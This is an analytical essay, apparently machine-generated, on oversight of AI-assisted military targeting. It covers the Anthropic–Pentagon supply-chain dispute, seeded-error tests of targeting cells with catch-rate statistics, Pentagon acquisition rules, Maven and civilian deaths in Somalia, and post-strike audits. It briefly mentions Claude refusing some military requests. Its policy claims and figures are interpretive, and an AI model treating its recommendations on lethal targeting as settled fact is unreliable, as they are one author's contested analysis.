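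Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company has also challenged the government's response in court. In its October petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the appeals court's ruling for the government gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

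The courts have split because the Pentagon relied on two statutes. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the first, which defines risk in terms of an "adversary". She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

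On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that this statute covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company couldn't change the model after delivery. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed version, and Anthropic had resolved the reported refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

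Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Michael said, also on 20 November, that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities.

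The Pentagon has a serious point that if commanders answer for an operation, a company that doesn't answer for it shouldn't be able to interrupt it halfway through. But a restriction that both sides know about before signing isn't an interruption, and a buyer who can't accept it can go elsewhere. A force can also test beforehand which requests a model refuses, and keep another tool ready. Excluding a supplier from the whole supply chain may discourage other developers from disclosing which uses their products are unfit for, and the developer's row in the table depends on that information.

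Limits set by a supplier are a weak safeguard because the supplier can drop them under commercial pressure and never sees the target file. Anthropic's two prohibitions concern autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so they would not have stopped a strike like the one on Minab, where the target passed through a chain of people.

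## Testing whether the safeguards work

A targeting chain can have a trained, named person in every role and still let a wrongful strike through. The force has to test those people together with their software to find out whether they would catch a bad target on a busy night.

In the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, a safeguard that seemed sound in design failed in use. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire without a deliberate human step. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a tactical director then ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and this automatically triggered the engagement that destroyed the F/A-18. The director either didn't know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure. One rehearsal with a real crew and a simulated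 aircraft might have exposed the flaw.

### An exercise with planted mistakes

The test needs a whole targeting cell, working with the screens, data links and shift pattern it would have in a war. Testers send it target nominations whose correct answers they already know. Most are sound, but some contain a seeded error, a mistake planted to see whether people catch it. One file might label a water tanker as a missile launcher, and another might cite two reports as independent when both come from the same informant. Some errors should be omissions, such as when the software labels a launcher correctly but doesn't mark the family beside it.

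Testers should vary how long analysts have to review each file. If the war plan allows two minutes, testers can run the same kinds of files at 20 seconds, two minutes and ten minutes. Nobody has published catch rates for a real targeting staff, and this test would supply them. If more time barely raises the catch rate, the analysts probably lack independent evidence, and the force should fix that before hiring more reviewers.

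To simulate stale data, testers can leave a building listed as a barracks in the database and put a newer note about a school in a separate system, as happened at Minab. They should count a miss even if no analyst could have found the note, because they are testing the whole chain rather than the analyst. To simulate degraded links, they can cut access to the original imagery at random and see whether staff hold the strike or approve it from a summary. Part of the test should take place at the end of a night shift, several nights into the exercise, because rested volunteers on a weekday morning will probably do better than staff in a war.

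The share of files with errors also matters. If every third file contains an error, reviewers will expect errors and look hard for them. With good software, the rate would probably be closer to one in 20. People also try harder when they know someone is watching, so the results of an announced exercise are best read as an upper limit on wartime performance. Planting flawed nominations among live ones would give more realistic results, but a planted nomination could lead to a real strike. A force that tries this needs a hidden block that stops planted files before they reach a weapon, and testers should first try to defeat the block.

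### Four measures

| Measure | Definition | How a poor cell could still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Seeded errors that someone stops before the point of no return, divided by all seeded errors | By rejecting nearly everything |
| False rejection rate | Sound targets that the cell rejects or loses through delay, divided by all sound targets | By approving nearly everything |
| Time to a successful override | Time from the first visible warning sign until the command takes effect | By leaving out the overrides that failed |
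| Reconstructable decisions | Decisions that an outsider can explain correctly from the records, divided by all decisions sampled | By keeping tidy records of bad decisions |

The catch rate and the false rejection rate mean little separately. A reviewer who rejects half of all files at random will catch about half of the seeded errors, but will also reject about half of the sound targets. Review is useful only if the catch rate is higher than the false rejection rate.

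Tests of override times should include slow channels. A tester might email the liaison office about a clinic in a building due for a strike and check whether the crew hears of it in time. The average is a poor summary, for the reason given in the timing test for overrides, so testers should report the share of overrides that came too late and the time within which 95 per cent succeeded.

For the last measure, an officer from another command receives the nomination records a week later and must say what information the reviewer saw, how old it was, who decided and why. Testers compare the answers with screen recordings. Military ethicist Joseph Chapa has warned that some AI systems may be difficult to audit after the fact, according to Military Times. An outsider should still be able to reconstruct the human decision, even if nobody can explain how the model arrived at its recommendation.

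### Why few overrides can be good or bad news

Commanders may be tempted to use a simpler figure, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, because it needs no special test. Let *q* be the share of nominations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers reject, and *d* the share of sound ones that they reject. The override rate is then

*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *d*.

Very different cells can produce the same result. The figures here are invented:

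| Per 10,000 nominations | Good software, alert reviewers | Poor software, passive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong nominations rejected | 90 | 120 |
| Sound nominations rejected | 40 | 9 |
| Override rate | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Wrong nominations approved | 10 | 880 |

The passive cell approves 88 times as many wrong targets, but a monthly report of override rates would not show this difference. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because either bad software or reviewers who distrust good software could cause it. Seeded errors remove the ambiguity because the testers know *q*.

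Changes in the rejection rate can be a useful warning. If the rate falls by half over two months and nobody has updated the model, reviewers may have stopped checking carefully. If software assigns files at random and one reviewer rejects a tenth as many as her colleagues, someone should find out why. But commanders shouldn't set a quota for rejections, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting sound targets.

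### How many planted errors a test needs

Suppose the cell catches all 60 seeded errors. A cell that sometimes misses errors could also have done this by luck. If its true miss rate is *m*, and the errors are independent, its chance of catching all *n* errors is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The usual approach is to find the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *m* ≈ 3 / *n*.

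The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the result a 95 per cent upper bound. It is about 5 per cent for 60 errors and about 1 per cent for 300.

| Seeded errors, all caught | The miss rate could still be | Files needed at one error in 20 | Reviewing time at ten minutes per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 400 | 67 hours |
| 60 | 5% | 1,200 | 200 hours |
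| 100 | 3% | 2,000 | 333 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 6,000 | 1,000 hours |

Seven reviewers on duty around the clock would need six days for the largest test, a small burden compared with the harm from missed errors. Suppose a campaign has 13,000 nominations, about the number of targets struck in Iran, and one in ten is wrong. Missing 5 per cent of the wrong nominations would lead to 65 wrongful strikes, and missing 1 per cent would lead to 13.

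A pass mark of 300 out of 300 is harsh, though. A cell with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, would fail about 78 per cent of the time. A longer test can allow some misses, because one miss in about 475 errors, or two in about 630, is also enough to show a miss rate below 1 per cent.

The arithmetic also assumes that each error is an independent trial, but a careless reviewer will miss several. If ten reviewers see 30 errors each, the standard correction divides the 300 errors by 1 + 29 × *ρ*, where *ρ* measures how similar one reviewer's results are to each other. With *ρ* at 0.1, the 300 errors count as only 77 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 4 per cent. It is therefore better to test many reviewers on a few errors each than a few reviewers on many.

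The bound also applies only to the mix of errors in the test. If 20 of the 300 errors involved stale data and the cell caught all 20, its miss rate for stale data could still be 14 per cent. Enlarging the sample does not help with kinds of error that the testers never thought of.

Most cells will probably need far fewer than 300 seeded errors. Skitka's student crews still followed 43 per cent of wrong instructions after training about automation bias. If a targeting cell caught 48 of 60 seeded errors, its true catch rate would probably lie between 68 and 89 per cent. That is precise enough to show that the cell isn't ready to work on targets in a town, and to compare it with another cell that uses a different screen.

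### What the Pentagon requires before it buys

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the Pentagon's purchasing rules would lead anyone to plan for such a test. They invented a programme that combines imagery, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. They followed both this programme and an ordinary flight-planning tool through the planning documents required by the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software, and rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

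Only testing received an "explicit" rating. Data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, management after delivery, and human oversight were all rated "partial". The core guidance calls for no dedicated document on human oversight and has no review gate for it. The Pentagon's principles on accountability and override are in separate papers on responsible AI. A programme could therefore move from planning into development without anyone checking that users will be able to override the software. The same guidance was adequate for the flight-planning tool, because a planner can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather.

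Even the good rating for testing depends on supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. The core instructions give less detail on how to evaluate software whose performance varies with terrain or weather. An office that overlooks the supplement may test a targeting model as if it performed the same in all conditions.

The study covered only the planning phase of a hypothetical targeting programme, and the author with acquisition experience made all the ratings alone. It establishes what the rules require, and a conscientious programme office could write an oversight plan without being required to. But the congressional auditors' findings on other AI projects give some reason to doubt that every office would.

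Lugo and Davis propose a separate branch of the pathway for AI. Programmes would have to document their training data, set triggers for monitoring, retraining and rollback, and include human oversight in the required planning documents. ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. A system would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. A model card, a standard summary of a model's properties, would list the assessments performed, the training data, the model's known failures and its appropriate uses.

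ARI's plan would have software certified before the purchase, when a supplier that still hopes for a contract has a strong reason to disclose faults. As a law, it would also be harder for the Pentagon to drop. But a certificate issued before the purchase is weak evidence of how the software will perform after a year of updates. The branch that Lugo and Davis propose would monitor the software through those updates, but it would depend on an instruction that the Pentagon can rewrite. The two proposals complement each other. Neither can replace a test of the cell, because before the purchase nobody knows who will use the software, on what shifts or with which data. Anna Mysyshyn's list of things to test, reported by Military Times, comes closer to such a test because it includes realistic time pressure and whether operators can interrupt the system.

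Supporters of fast adoption can object that certification delays software that might prevent errors. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the same congressional hearing as Mysyshyn that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. The objection is reasonable for software that only raises doubts about targets, but weaker for software that adds names or buildings to a target list. A force could field the software that only raises doubts first, with lighter checks.

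ARI also wants a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. It argues that people can't form even a basic picture of a situation in less than about three seconds and gain little after seven. The research it cites includes a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who faced a much simpler question than whether a house is a lawful target. ARI's own paper says that an operator with ten seconds or less can't process and override a recommendation, so five seconds is an odd choice. ARI calls the minimum a precondition, not a guarantee, but even the 20-second checks alleged in the Lavender case would have met it. A required catch rate would be a better standard, because a force could meet it only by giving people the time they need.

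### Somalia before and after Maven

Acceptance tests happen before a war, and the obvious next question is what happened once a system was in use. Maven's early years in Somalia have produced one of the few attempts at an answer. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, published the analysis with The Intercept on 18 November 2026. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, relies on the journalist Katrina Manson's finding that Maven reached the Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The comparison covers the two years on either side of that date, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures:

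| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and about 19 from more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. The shares correspond to roughly 9 strikes before and 32 after, and a difference in shares at least this large would appear about one time in four if the underlying risk had not changed.

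Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The data support this claim, which is more modest than the headlines suggest, but they don't establish that Maven caused the rise, because other things changed at about the same time. In spring 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, strikes had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military also used private contractors more. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, the designation reduced vetting by other agencies and allowed strikes on anyone the military deemed a member of the militant group al-Shabab, where previously the person also had to threaten the United States.

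The looser rules came about eight months before Maven, so the "before" period already includes some strikes under them. Splitting that period at spring 2017 would be a simple improvement. If deaths per strike had already risen by that summer, the rules would be a more likely cause than Maven.

More recent events show how much a change in rules alone can increase strikes. In 2025, when Maven had been in Somalia for seven years, the US military carried out 124 strikes there, nearly double the previous annual record, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). A spokeswoman for US Africa Command, which runs operations there, linked the increase to a directive that gave commanders more authority to approve strikes.

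The records also have weaknesses. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The later period therefore includes a change of record-keeper. Official counts are far lower. The Intercept (2020) reported that Africa Command had acknowledged two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations.

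The comparison may also hide a benefit of Maven, since looser rules might have led to even more deaths per strike without it. But Maven is meant to find more targets faster, and the data mainly show more strikes. Only the Pentagon can settle this, by releasing which strikes used the software so that researchers can compare strikes with and without it under the same rules. For now, establishing AI's role in a large enough sample is "nigh impossible", according to the analysis itself.

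Palantir, which became Maven's main contractor after Google withdrew in 2018, told the journalists that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Bot Mutiny reports no figures from Palantir's reply and no response from the Pentagon.

### Retesting after an update

A test result holds only for the model, people and conditions in the test. Bot Mutiny reports Manson's finding that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. ARI reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine, Maven's vision software, trained on images of Afghanistan, was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until its training data included satellite images of the country.

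A force should therefore repeat its tests when any of these things happens:

- The developer changes the model, its training data or the confidence threshold.
- The force moves to new terrain, or the enemy starts using new decoys.
- Someone changes the screen, the sources behind it or the time allowed per file.
- The override rate moves sharply and nobody knows why.
- A credible report says that a strike gravely harmed civilians.

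Repeating the 300-error test after every weekly update would take 1,000 hours of reviewing a week, which no staff would accept. Most updates need only an automatic test on a large set of stored files that the developer has never seen, with a return to the old version if the new one does worse. The full cell should repeat its test after bigger changes and at fixed intervals, even when the new model is clearly better, because people check a more reliable aid less carefully.

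Lugo and Davis found that the Pentagon's guidance doesn't specify how much decline in performance should trigger retraining. They warn that programme offices may treat a major change to a model as an ordinary software update. The Pentagon could build on a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, which supports performance standards for new versions and test data that the agency itself controls.

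### Investigations and audits

Investigations of civilian harm should supply new material for the tests, but the American record in Somalia is discouraging. In April 2018 a US drone strike there killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, the two casualties that Africa Command acknowledged. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that the task force watched and noted each person getting into the pickup truck, but mistook the woman and child for one man. The inquiry found that everyone had followed standard procedures.

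If so, the procedures failed, and the inquiry should have started there. An investigator could use the footage as a seeded error to test how many other teams make the same mistake under the same procedures. If most do, disciplining one team would have changed little.

The standard of proof also matters. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that Africa Command confirmed it carried out strikes near Jamaame in November 2025 but said the evidence linking them to reported civilian deaths did not meet the "preponderance of evidence" standard. Africa Command did not say whether it had interviewed witnesses. Preponderance of evidence may be the right standard for accepting responsibility, but it is too high for deciding whether to look for a fault. A credible report of civilian deaths should be enough for someone to open the nomination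 file.

The file also has to record whether AI was involved. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and US Central Command's technology chief said that Maven had helped identify them, according to Airwars. Later that year the military accepted that two civilians had "more likely than not" died, as Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports. Yet the Pentagon couldn't say whether AI had contributed to reported civilian deaths in Iraq that year. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told the congressional hearing that the Pentagon's annual civilian casualty report, required by Section 1057 of a defence law, should state whether AI contributed to an incident.

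Investigations usually begin with a complaint, so they miss strikes that nobody can or will report. Feldstein wants the Pentagon to review operations afterwards to check whether AI-assisted systems identified the intended targets correctly. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) lists continuous legal and technical audits among the practices that 47 lawyers, soldiers, engineers and other specialists helped to identify. Auditors from outside the command should choose the strikes at random. By the same arithmetic as for seeded errors, if they checked 300 of 13,000 strikes and found nothing wrong, up to about 130 of the 13,000 could still be wrongful.

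Such an audit needs staff and data, and the Pentagon has been losing both. Its programme for reducing civilian harm dates from a 2022 action plan and includes a centre for analysis and training that federal law requires the Pentagon to run. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general published a review of the programme's implementation, which found, according to Military Times, that staff had left or moved to other work, that funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Without a common platform, an auditor would have to collect the evidence from each command separately. Outsiders have even less evidence in Somalia, where Africa Command stopped giving reporters its casualty assessments in spring 2025.
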